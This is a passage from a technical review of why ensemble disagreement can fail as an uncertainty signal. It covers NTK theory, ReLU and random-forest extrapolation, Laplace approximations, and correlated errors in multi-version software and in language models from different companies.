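Other researchers defend a looser Bayesian reading. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) regard a deep ensemble as an approximate average over several separate peaks of the posterior, and Wild and colleagues (2023) connect ensembles to variational inference, a standard way of approximating posteriors. Gillis and Trappenberg cite both but conclude that deep ensembles lack the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) finds an exact correspondence in a special case. If networks of ordinary width are replaced by their linear approximations and trained, they are samples from a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model of functions, with the tangent kernel as its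 covariance.

The courier's linear model is another such case, because its K is proportional to Θ. Its disagreement about snow is the exact posterior uncertainty of someone who was almost certain in advance that a centimetre of snow changes the delivery time by less than two seconds. In winter, that person would be confidently wrong by 50 minutes. This prior is only a by-product of how the software sets the starting weights. He and colleagues note that real models are always misspecified, so they can't say in general when their more cautious ensemble will do better.

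### Networks of ordinary width

In networks of finite width, the tangent kernel also varies randomly between ensemble members. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) separates the effect of this variation from that of the random starting function. The variance due to the starting function persists as the networks get wider, while the terms that involve the random kernel shrink in proportion to 1/width. In a two-dimensional example with 300 networks, the variance from the starting function increased with distance from the data, but the variance from the kernel alone depended on the angle between the new input and the data. The kernel's contribution also depends on the training labels, so the variance is independent of the labels only at infinite width.

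Kobayashi and colleagues then removed each source of randomness in turn. The table gives the AUROC of variance as a warning score for ensembles of ten small networks trained on 1,000 images of animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 data set.

| Randomness in the ensemble | House numbers (SVHN) | Scenes (LSUN) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting function and kernel | 52% | 79% |
| Kernel only | 56% | 69% |
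| Starting function only | 51% | 76% |

None of the ensembles was much better than chance at recognising house numbers as unfamiliar. Removing the random starting function helped slightly with house numbers but made it harder to detect scenes. In a much larger network trained on all of CIFAR-10, removing it improved detection on most of the unfamiliar data sets. How unfamiliar an input appears therefore depends partly on which random elements the engineer leaves in.

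Dern and colleagues question whether this kind of disagreement measures missing data. They study models with random, fixed hidden units. Only the output weights are trained, starting from zero, so the members have no random starting function and differ only because their hidden units do. Dern and colleagues prove that, if each member has more hidden units than there are training examples, the average of infinitely many members equals a single infinitely wide model at every input. The variance is therefore the expected squared difference between one member and the infinitely wide model, which measures how much the prediction would change if the network were much larger. As the members get wider, their disagreement goes to zero everywhere, including where there are no data.

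This is consistent with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the kernel's contribution shrinks with width, but it does not cover the variance from a random starting function, which Dern and colleagues exclude by starting from zero. They also concede that such models cannot fully explain neural networks. They cite Abe and colleagues (2022) as evidence that the result carries over to neural networks. That study compared ensembles with wider single networks, for example four image classifiers of a standard design with one network four times as wide. The ensemble's predictions correlated strongly with the wide network's, input by input, on both familiar and out-of-distribution data.

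### Networks that settle on different solutions

The theory of wide networks describes training in which the weights barely move. In ordinary networks, the weights can move far, and their starting values can then determine which of many solutions training reaches. Ensemble members may therefore differ much more than we would expect from their starting functions.

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared image-classification networks trained from different random starts with snapshots of one network taken during a single training run. The snapshots largely agreed with each other. Networks from different starts were about equally accurate, but their weights pointed in almost perpendicular directions and they made different predictions. Fort and colleagues also traced a curved path through weight space from one trained network to another. Accuracy hardly changed along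 the path but the predictions did, so many different functions fit the data about equally well.

They then gave images of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10, and measured how far the predictions of five networks diverged from their average, a quantity closely related to mutual information. The divergence was 0.384 for networks trained independently from random starts and 0.153 for snapshots from one run. For networks made by adding random noise to the weights of a single solution, it could be as low as 0.034. This is good evidence that random starts produce real differences on unfamiliar images, and larger ones than snapshots or weight noise do. But these are averages over many images, so the networks could still agree closely on some of them.

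Random starts contributed more to these differences than the order of the examples, although order mattered more when training took larger steps. With both held fixed, runs on one type of processor always produced the same function, but runs on another type still produced slightly different predictions.

Fort and colleagues calculated how often their networks would disagree if each one's mistakes were random and independent of the others'. Two ten-class classifiers with 90% accuracy, for example, would disagree on about 19% of test images under this assumption. All of their networks, even the independent runs, disagreed less than the calculation predicted.

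Networks with some architectures tend to converge to very similar functions whatever their random starting weights. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports this "epistemic collapse" in networks that make predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a social network, by combining information from neighbouring nodes. It also derives an upper limit on how much these networks can disagree, based on the structure of the graph and how much the values at neighbouring nodes can differ. An ensemble of such networks can show little disagreement about a node even when few data support the prediction.

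## Can all the models be confident and agree far from the data?

All the models in an ensemble can be confident and agree far from the data, and with common kinds of classifier this can happen under ordinary conditions. The networks that Fort and colleagues trained gave different predictions for photographs of house numbers, but those photographs have pixel values in the same range as the training images. An input is more plainly far from the data when one of its features lies well outside the training range, such as a drug dose of 100 when no training dose exceeded 8. A model's prediction there depends mainly on how its type of function extrapolates beyond that range. Ensemble members usually share an architecture, so their functions tend to extrapolate in similar ways even when their starting weights differ.

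### How a single network becomes certain

Theory covers this question best for ReLU networks, which are among the most widely used. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. However many units the network has, its function therefore consists of straight pieces. Each piece covers an interval if there is one input feature, and a polytope, which is a region with flat sides, if there are several. Inside each polytope the network is affine, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant.

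For example, a classifier with one feature and two units might compute

logit = 2 max(0, x − 1) − 1.5 max(0, x − 3),

where the logit is the raw score that the final step converts into a probability. The logit is 0 up to x = 1, rises by 2 per unit of x until x = 3, and rises by 0.5 per unit after that. Beyond 3 it equals 0.5x + 2.5 for every x, because the function has no more bends.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that the same thing happens in any number of dimensions. Multiplying all the features of an input by a growing factor α moves it away from the origin in a straight line. Because polytopes are convex, the line crosses each one in a single unbroken stretch, so the input can never re-enter a polytope it has left. The network has only finitely many polytopes, so the input eventually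 enters one that extends to infinity and stays there. From then on, the logit of every class changes linearly with α.

The final step, softmax, exponentiates the logits and divides each by the sum. If class k has the steepest logit, its probability is

1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−gapⱼ)),

where gapⱼ is the lead of class k over class j. Every lead grows in proportion to distance, so the exponentials vanish and the probability approaches 1. With two classes, a lead of 7 already gives 99.9%. If the lead is 0.5x, that happens at x = 14.

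The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in the outer polytope, a condition that Hein and colleagues call very weak. The theorem also excludes the rare directions in which two logits tie for steepest. The winning class is the one whose logit is steepest in that polytope, and the proof does not use the true label.

Hein and colleagues also measured how much they had to multiply the pixel values of random noise images to make a network 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100, and 28.1 for house numbers. Valid pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images. The theorem does not apply to a bounded range like this one, but when they moved the pixel values back into it, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of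 the images.

Adjusting the outputs after training does not solve the problem. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides the logits by a constant. Dividing by 10 turns a lead of 0.5x into 0.05x, so the classifier still reaches 99.9% confidence, but at x = 140 instead of 14. A system that rejects low-confidence inputs would accept these. Hein and colleagues had more success with training that penalises confidence on noise images and on the variations of them that produce the highest confidence. This raised the median factor from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST, but it stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Retraining cannot remove the effect entirely, because the network is still affine on its outer polytopes.

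### What happens to disagreement

An ensemble could still give a warning if its members became certain of different classes. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) studies what happens to an ensemble of ReLU classifiers when a single feature grows without limit, as when one of a patient's laboratory values is extreme and the rest are ordinary. Each member has its own polytopes, and the input eventually stays inside one polytope of each member. Ulmer and Cinà prove that four scores then approach fixed values: the highest class probability, the variance of the members' probabilities, the entropy of their average, and the mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of member.

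Suppose three members classify inputs as A or B, and their logits for A are 0.5x, 0.8x and 1.2x. The last column of the table shows the variance if the first member's slope is −0.5 instead.

| x | Members' probabilities of A | Variance | Variance with a slope of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73, 0.83, 0.92 | 0.006 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.92, 0.98, 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.186 |
| 20 | all above 0.9999 | below one billionth | 0.222 |

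With three positive slopes, the variance of the predicted probabilities peaks near x = 2 and then falls toward zero, even though the logits keep moving apart. At x = 20 the logits are 10, 16 and 24, and their standard deviation is ten times what it was at x = 2, but softmax maps all three to a probability of nearly 1. If one slope is negative, that member's probability for B approaches 1 as x grows, while the other members' probabilities for A approach 1. The variance then tends to 2/9 and the mutual information to 0.92 bits, which is a strong warning.

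When every member is certain, their disagreement depends only on how the votes split. A five-member ensemble with two classes can then have only three levels of variance: 0 if the vote is unanimous, 0.16 if it is four to one, and 0.24 if it is three to two.

The theorem thus predicts a constant level of disagreement, which may be low or high. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such ensembles cannot reliably identify OOD inputs because their uncertainty stops changing. The theorem alone does not support that conclusion, since a constant variance of 0.24 would stand out if familiar inputs scored near zero. Ulmer and Cinà accept that detection could in theory succeed when the members are diverse enough. In practice, it depends on how often the members' outermost slopes favour the same class.

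The training data often give the members' logits slopes of the same sign, so five members will all pick the same class more often than the 1 in 16 cases expected if each picked one of two classes at random. In the earlier drug example, every network that fits the data must have a logit that rises somewhere between a dose of 2, which did nothing, and a dose of 6, which worked. Nothing in the data makes the logit turn down after 8, so it will probably keep rising, and the ensemble will give a probability near 1 that a dose of 100 helps. For a feature unrelated to the label, the data do not determine the sign of the slope, and the starting weights matter more. Ensembles are therefore likely to agree most on extreme values of the features that were most useful in training.

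### Along the decision boundaries

The proof assumes that every logit of every member depends on the growing feature once the input reaches its final polytope. This assumption fails if a decision boundary, where two classes are equally probable, runs parallel to the axis of that feature. An input that moves along such a boundary stays at 50/50 no matter how far it goes, and a small change in another feature can still alter the prediction. The same exception occurs if two logits have equal nonzero slopes, since softmax depends only on the difference between the logits.

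Ulmer and Cinà illustrate this with 500 training points that form two interlocking crescents. For a single network, they found that about 6.3% of the plotted points violated the assumption, all in one outer polytope. The theorem also considers only movement along one axis at a time, which eventually takes an input away from a slanted boundary it starts near.

The boundaries of different members rarely coincide, so in some places some members confidently predict one class while the rest confidently predict the other. Suppose two classifiers have straight boundaries that cross at an angle of 10 degrees. They disagree inside two wedges, which get wider with distance but cover only 20 of the 360 degrees of directions. Far enough out in the other directions, about 94% of them, both classifiers are confident and agree. Real boundaries bend, but those of ReLU networks are also straight far enough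 out.

In Ulmer and Cinà's plots, the variance of an ordinary ensemble hardly changed across the plane. Its mutual information was more useful, but it stayed low in a tube-shaped region that extended well past the data. That region almost disappeared with an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages the members to differ.

They left open whether their result extends to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use. Measurements in *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) suggest that it does. In 14 of 15 GELU networks trained to predict x², the output grew without limit on both sides. Each GELU unit grows in one direction and goes to zero in the other, but a trained network normally contains units that face both ways, so its output can grow on both sides. If the logits of a GELU classifier grow in the same way, its softmax will saturate too.

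### Forests give the same answer at any distance

Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, show the problem more simply. A tree splits the inputs at a series of thresholds and predicts the average training value within each final group. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out that a forest's prediction is a weighted average of training values, so it can never fall outside their range. This mattered for the paper's forecasts of corn yields, because a forest trained on past harvests cannot predict a record yield.

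Suppose the truth is y = 2x and the training examples are the whole numbers from 0 to 10. Each tree in a large forest learns from 11 examples drawn with replacement and keeps splitting until every leaf contains a single value of x. For any x of 10 or more, a tree predicts twice the largest x in its sample. About 65% of the trees drew the example at 10 and predict 20. Another 24% have 9 as their largest value and predict 18, and the rest predict less. The trees' predictions average 19.0, with a standard deviation of 1.6.

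These figures are the same at x = 11 and x = 1,000, because every tree puts both inputs in its last leaf. At x = 11 the true value is 22, so the forest is wrong by 3, which is less than two standard deviations. At x = 1,000 the true value is 2,000, and the error is more than 1,200 standard deviations. The spread is the same at x = 10, so a threshold strict enough to reject x = 1,000 would also reject the last training example. If every tree learned from the full data set instead of a resample, they would all predict 20 and the spread would be zero.

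*Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) uses a random forest to predict a planet's radius from properties of the planet and its star. When the researchers varied only the star's temperature, the predicted radius of the planet TOI-163 b was the same for every temperature below 4,500 K, including temperatures outside the training range. They warn that estimates outside that range are unreliable.

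A forest can give better uncertainty estimates without making better predictions. *Mondrian Forests for Large-Scale Regression when Uncertainty Matters* (2015) introduces a forest whose uncertainty estimates are better calibrated than those of earlier forests, especially far from the training data. The forest's predictions are still confined to the range of values seen in training.

### Functions that level off

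The predictions of some neural networks also approach a constant far from the data. Rocha and colleagues trained a network with sigmoid units, whose output is bounded in both directions, on x² for inputs between −3 and 3. Outside that range, its predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the training data are symmetric and reach only 9. These levels depend on the network's weights, so an ensemble of sigmoid networks should have a fixed spread far from the data, much like a forest.

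In ensembles of some other models, every member's prediction approaches the same constant far from the data. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near particular training examples. Far from all of those examples, the logits go to zero, so each of K classes gets a probability of 1/K. They regard this as the minimum to expect of any classifier. But an ensemble of such networks behaves like the five members that all predicted 50/50. Each prediction is as uncertain as possible, but the members agree, so a system that relied on disagreement alone would treat the input as safe.

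Something similar can happen in large modern networks. Kang and colleagues tested networks with high-dimensional inputs on eight data sets with distribution shift. As the inputs became more unusual, the predictions moved towards a constant, roughly the best single prediction possible without looking at the input. Rocha and colleagues, who discuss this finding, explain it partly by normalisation layers, which keep the values inside a network within bounds. They limit their own claim about unbounded growth to regression networks without such layers.

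For a classifier, the best constant prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data. If all the ensemble members revert to this prediction far from the data and the classes are equally common, confidence falls but disagreement does not rise. If instead 95% of the training patients were healthy, the members will confidently agree that a patient unlike those in the training data has a 95% chance of being healthy, without using any information about that patient.

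### Regression networks drift apart, but not always fast enough

When a ReLU network predicts a number, its output doesn't pass through a softmax, so growing differences between ensemble members stay visible. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of two-layer ReLU networks quickly become linear along any direction outside the training range. If the members have slightly different slopes there, the spread of their predictions grows in proportion to distance. A threshold on the spread will then reject any input far enough away, so disagreement is a better warning in regression than in classification.

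However, the error can grow faster than the disagreement. Suppose five networks learn y = x² from inputs between −3 and 3. Beyond 3, their predictions continue in straight lines from the correct value of 9, with slopes of 5.8, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2. All five are reasonable continuations, since the true curve has a slope of 6 at x = 3. At a distance d beyond 3, the standard deviation of the predictions is 0.14d, while the error of their average is d².

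At x = 10, the networks predict 51 on average with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the truth is 100. At x = 100, they predict 591 with a standard deviation of 13.7, and the truth is 10,000. The standard deviation grows 14-fold between these points, while the error grows 192-fold. An operator who rejects predictions with a standard deviation above 0.5 would accept every input up to about x = 6.5, where the average prediction is already wrong by more than 12. Rocha and colleagues observed this kind of error in a trained GELU network, which predicted about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000.

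If the true function continued in a straight line with a slope of 6, the average would be right at every distance, but the spread would be the same as before. Such cases do occur. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* reports that ReLU networks extrapolate linear functions well across many training settings. Rocha and colleagues add that a network can also extrapolate a function with bends, such as the absolute value of x, if the training range includes all the bends. A network trained on only three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth will not predict the other forty-seven.

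The spread may also not grow at all. For example, the courier company's models agreed exactly on a 1,000-kilometre summer delivery. Rocha and colleagues report that deep ensembles were confidently wrong far from the data when tested on a radial chirp, a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. A model that had recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3% of the distant questions from the training data alone.

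### Adding uncertainty to the last layer

The logits of ReLU classifiers spread out with distance from the training data, so one remedy is to account for that spread before softmax hides it. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the final layer's fixed weights with a bell curve of plausible weights and average the predictions over it. This acts like an ensemble with infinitely many members that differ only in their last layer.

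In the three-member example, the slopes 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 have a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.29. In a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, about 0.2% of slopes are negative. Far from the data, positive slopes give a probability of 1 and negative slopes give 0, so the average confidence tends to 99.8% instead of 100%. The size of the improvement depends on the width of the curve. With a standard deviation of 1, about 20% of slopes would be negative and confidence would tend to 80%.

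Kristiadi and colleagues use a standard approximation for two classes. If the logit has mean m and variance v, then

confidence ≈ σ(|m| / √(1 + πv/8)),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts a logit into a probability. For a large input, m and the square root of v both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio settles at a constant and confidence stays below 1. They prove an upper bound on this limit even if only the last layer has uncertain weights.

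They get the bell curve from a Laplace approximation, which centres it on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the training objective. A weight gets a wide distribution if changing it hardly affects the fit. The method needs no retraining, and when there are only two classes, it doesn't change which one the network predicts. The table shows average confidence on noise images whose pixel values the researchers multiplied by 2,000.

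| Training data | Ordinary network | Uncertain last layer | Uniform prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 10% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.7% | 27.5% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 1% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100.0% | 99.9% | 10% |

The method works well on three of the data sets but fails on the digits, where confidence barely changes. A version that needs more computation, with uncertain weights in every layer, reduced confidence on the digits to 55.6%. The theorem covers only two classes, so it does not guarantee that the method works in any of these tests. Even with two classes, the theorem's bound on confidence is close to 100%, and therefore not useful, if the bell curve is very narrow in any direction.

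Engineers can widen the bell curve by assuming a larger range of plausible weights in advance, but this also reduces confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the range using noise images, so the method was tuned on inputs somewhat like those in the test. In a network trained to distinguish two similar digits, the method lowered average confidence on familiar images from 99.9% to 79.4% without changing the network's predictions.

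The follow-up paper *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) addresses the problem that confidence settles at a constant that may still be high. Its method adds a random term to each logit, with a variance that grows as the cube of the distance from the data. The mean of the logit grows only in proportion to distance, so the ratio in the formula shrinks as one over the square root of distance. An input 100 times as far away has a tenth of the ratio. As distance grows, confidence approaches that of a uniform prediction for any number of classes.

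The added variance depends on an input's distance from the training data, not on what the trained networks predict, so it lowers confidence on a distant input even if the network extrapolates correctly there. It also grows slowly near the data, so it has little effect on moderately unusual inputs. To improve this, Kristiadi and colleagues apply the same idea to the values inside the network, where an input can be far from the training examples even if its pixels are not. When they tuned the added variance on noise images, OOD inputs became easier to detect, but calibration on familiar inputs worsened slightly. They expected this trade-off because unfamiliar images often lie close to the training data, and a single scale for each layer cannot assign high variance to the unfamiliar images and low variance to the familiar ones.

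## Why do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

Models can also agree on a wrong answer close to the training data, where they aren't extrapolating. Ensemble members usually share training examples, labels and an architecture, and many now start from the same pretrained network. Any of these can lead all the members to make the same mistake. The more strongly their errors are correlated, the weaker the evidence their agreement provides that an answer is right.

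### The price of correlated errors

Suppose five classifiers are each wrong on 10% of inputs. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong on one input in 100,000 (0.1⁵), so a unanimous answer is almost certainly right.

Errors stop being independent as soon as some inputs are harder than others. The beta-binomial model is a simple way to describe this. Each input has a difficulty, which is the probability that any given member gets it wrong, and these difficulties follow a beta distribution. On inputs of equal difficulty, the members err independently. An average difficulty of 10% and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of any two members correspond to a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9. Most inputs are then very easy and a few are nearly impossible. The probability that all five members are wrong is

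(0.1/1) × (1.1/2) × (2.1/3) × (3.1/4) × (4.1/5) ≈ 2.4%.

The first factor is the chance that the first member is wrong. Each later factor is the chance that the next member is wrong when all the earlier ones are, and this chance rises from 55% for the second member to 82% for the fifth.

| Five members, each wrong 10% of the time | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All five right | 59.0% | 79.0% |
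| Majority wrong | 0.86% | 8.4% |
| All five wrong | 0.001% | 2.4% |

With two classes, members that are all wrong also agree. If a person reviews every split vote, they catch 99.9% of the majority's errors in the independent case but only 71% in the correlated case. Unanimous answers in the correlated case are wrong about 3% of the time, compared with 10% for a single member, so agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right. But adding members helps little. Ten members are all wrong on 1.3% of inputs, and lowering that rate to one in 100,000 would take about 29,000 members.

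The correlation between members' errors does not determine how often all of them are wrong either. Suppose the members act as copies of one classifier on a random half of the inputs and err independently on the other half. The correlation between two members is again 0.5, but all five are wrong on 5% of inputs, and adding more members would not lower that rate.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

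Software engineers ran into this problem long before deep ensembles existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and a voter outputs the majority's answer. Some systems stop when the versions disagree. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 disconnect if the outputs of two programs differ by too much for too long, and a Swedish railway system switches its signals to red. Knight and Leveson describe both systems in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) and test the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They note that researchers in two earlier experiments had counted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed, so those researchers could not have noticed a shared error.

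Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

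Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of the inputs. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed together. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment and a new replication, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the 127 expected by chance from their individual failure rates.

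The students had worked separately on the same problem, but when Knight and Leveson asked which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. This matches the beta-binomial model's assumption that some inputs are harder than others and that the same inputs are hard for everyone.

*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reported a milder result. It found 61 distinct faults in twenty programs, and fewer than 12% of them were correlated. Most of the correlated faults were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification, the only document that all the programmers had used.

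In the June 2026 replication, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents, which are language models that write software. Agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance test. The table gives the number of inputs, out of a million, on which at least two programs failed, as reported by Shape of Code.

| Programs | Expected if independent | Actual |
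|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Coding agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Coding agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Coding agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs shared fewer failures than the students', but in Pascal and Rust they still shared about 70 times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. The counts for the three languages are almost identical, which suggests that the agents misread the same parts of the problem whatever language they wrote in.

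When the claimed reliability is very high, it is impossible to measure the correlation between failures and allow for it. Butler and Finelli make this argument in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, about software whose failure could kill people. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10 billion runs, and checking that would take many billions of tests. The problem is worse for an ensemble far from its training data, where there may be no labelled tests at all.

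### Shared labels and shared shortcuts

For a trained model, the labels serve as the specification. Suppose the radiologists who labelled a hospital's training scans routinely mistook a harmless kind of scar for a tumour. All five models would learn to make the same mistake. Training from different starting weights would not prevent this, and neither would bagging, because every resample would contain the mislabelled scans. More scans labelled by the same radiologists would only make the models agree more closely on the mistake.

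Models trained on correct labels can also make the same mistakes if more than one feature predicts the labels. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images by placing a handwritten digit above a colour photograph. Every image in one class had a zero and a car, and every image in the other had a one and a truck. A network could learn the task from either half, though the digits are much easier to tell apart.

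Shah and colleagues trained four standard image classifiers with different architectures on 50,000 of these images, and all four reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced one half of each image at a time with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Randomizing the digits removed any relation between the networks' scores and the true class, while randomizing the photographs hardly changed the scores. All four networks had learned to use the digit and ignore the photograph, even though one of the architectures could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

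Given an image of a truck underneath a zero, these networks would all confidently classify it as a car. If the link between digits and vehicles is only an accident of how the data was collected, that answer is wrong, and nothing in the members' predictions would reveal the error. Shah and colleagues point out that a network should be confident only when all the predictive features agree. These networks used only the digit, so they could not detect a conflict.

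Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. A feature that is low in one class and high in the other needs only one threshold. A "three-slab" feature, which is near zero in one class and either very low or very high in the other, needs two. The three-slab feature can have the same average in both classes, so early in training its effects on the weights mostly cancel, while the simpler feature pushes them steadily in one direction. Once the simple feature classifies the training examples correctly, little error remains to drive further learning. Shah and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, the weights on the three-slab feature barely move from their starting values. The courier company's weight for snow behaved in much the same way because its data contained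 no snow, whereas here training leaves the second feature unused even though it is present in the data and useful.

Networks may even prefer a simple feature to more accurate complex ones. In another test, the simple feature could predict the label 95% of the time, while each complex feature could predict it perfectly. Networks of six sizes all relied on the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on test data. Since they used the same imperfect feature, many of their errors probably fell on the same examples.

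Combining independently trained networks improved the predictions somewhat, but the ensembles still used none of the complex features. Mixing architectures may not help much either. Shah and colleagues looked for a small change to the inputs that would mislead a network, and found essentially the same change for three very different kinds of network, because all three relied on the same simple feature.

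These data sets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the results hold more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, 2023) note that the early evidence came from partly synthetic data, whose features are easy to specify. They define simplicity bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Natural photographs contain many weak cues of similar simplicity, and different ensemble members can rely on different ones. Fort and colleagues' networks did differ from each other, though less than they would have if their errors were independent.

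### Language models from different companies

An ensemble of language models from several companies should be more varied than a deep ensemble, since its members differ in architecture, training data and developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how much such models' mistakes differ, using 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another, Stanford's HELM.

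For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two wrong answers were the same. The earlier arithmetic left out this overlap. When a question has more than two possible answers, five members can all be wrong and still disagree, and their disagreement would still serve as a warning. The warning fails only if all five give the same wrong answer.

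On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On the first leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others to people and models alike. And if the answer key has mistakes, two models that both give the right answer will count as sharing an error.

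Kim and colleagues estimated which properties of a pair of models are associated with higher agreement. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the company. Their estimates imply that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same answer 60% of the time, rising to about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the increase, since they make up a larger share of the apparent errors of accurate models. Even so, better models seem to make less independent mistakes.

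Some close matches have an obvious cause. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, and one is probably the other with vision added. But a Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.9% of their shared errors, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. An engineer who combined those two models because they came from different companies would have gained almost no variety.

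Correlated errors also affect systems that use one model to grade another. When Kim and colleagues used a judge model's answers as the answer key, the judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

In a simulated job market with up to 20 firms, each firm chose a language model at random, used it to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. Independent random rankings would leave only about 0.3% of applicants without an interview at any of 20 firms, but the language models' rankings left out about 20%. Some of that overlap is legitimate, since good rankings should agree about weak candidates, but the result shows that 20 models can amount to far fewer than 20 separate judgments.

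### Disagreement can shrink as models grow

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found in several experiments that larger ensemble members disagreed less than smaller ones, even when data were scarce. One might expect them to disagree more, because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. Fellaji and Pennerath trained ensembles of ten networks with two hidden layers, varied the layer width and the number of training images, and measured the mutual information on test images.

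With handwritten digits, more data reduced disagreement, as it should, but so did widening the networks. With CIFAR-10, disagreement was low for wide networks trained on few images, where it was expected to peak. This region is called the hole. The wider networks were not less accurate, so the low disagreement did not come from a general failure to learn. A similar hole appeared when the varied predictions came from switching off random units in a single network.

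An ensemble of ten convolutional networks showed the same problem when training data was scarce. Disagreement rose as the training set grew to about a thousand images, then fell as it grew further. With few training images, disagreement was about the same for correct and wrong predictions, so it could not flag errors even on familiar inputs.

Fellaji and Pennerath do not establish the cause. One possible factor is that all networks of a given kind made the same number of passes over their training sets, so those trained on few images probably had far fewer weight updates. Barely trained networks can all give equally vague predictions, in which case they do not disagree.

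The hole made it harder to detect unfamiliar images. For large networks trained on little data, the AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs fell below 50%, so the ensembles disagreed more about familiar images than about unfamiliar ones. It also fell below 50% for small networks trained on a lot of data, which Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain. Large networks trained on plenty of data told the two kinds of image apart well.

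*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* proposes that a wide network acts like an ensemble. Suppose the predictions of single networks have a variance of 0.16. Averages over independent groups of four networks then have a variance of 0.04, and averages over groups of sixteen have a variance of 0.01. The networks within each group differ as much as before, but averaging cancels most of those differences. If each wide network behaves like such an average, the members of an ensemble of wide networks will barely disagree, even far from the training data.

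The paper tests this by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into equal groups of up to twelve. As the groups got larger, the mutual information between them on images of house numbers shrank, and the AUROC slowly got worse.

Whether a single wide network really averages over hidden sub-networks is harder to establish. In ensembles trained on handwritten digits, disagreement, measured by mutual information, fell as the members got wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. The paper extracted ten overlapping sub-networks from one wide network, choosing them to fit the training data but differ from each other, and these recovered much of the lost disagreement. The paper acknowledges that, because the sub-networks were chosen to differ, their existence does not prove that the wide network works by averaging them. It also cites the theory of infinitely wide networks as a case in which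 disagreement vanishes, but Kobayashi and colleagues' results show that some remains when members have ordinary random initial weights.

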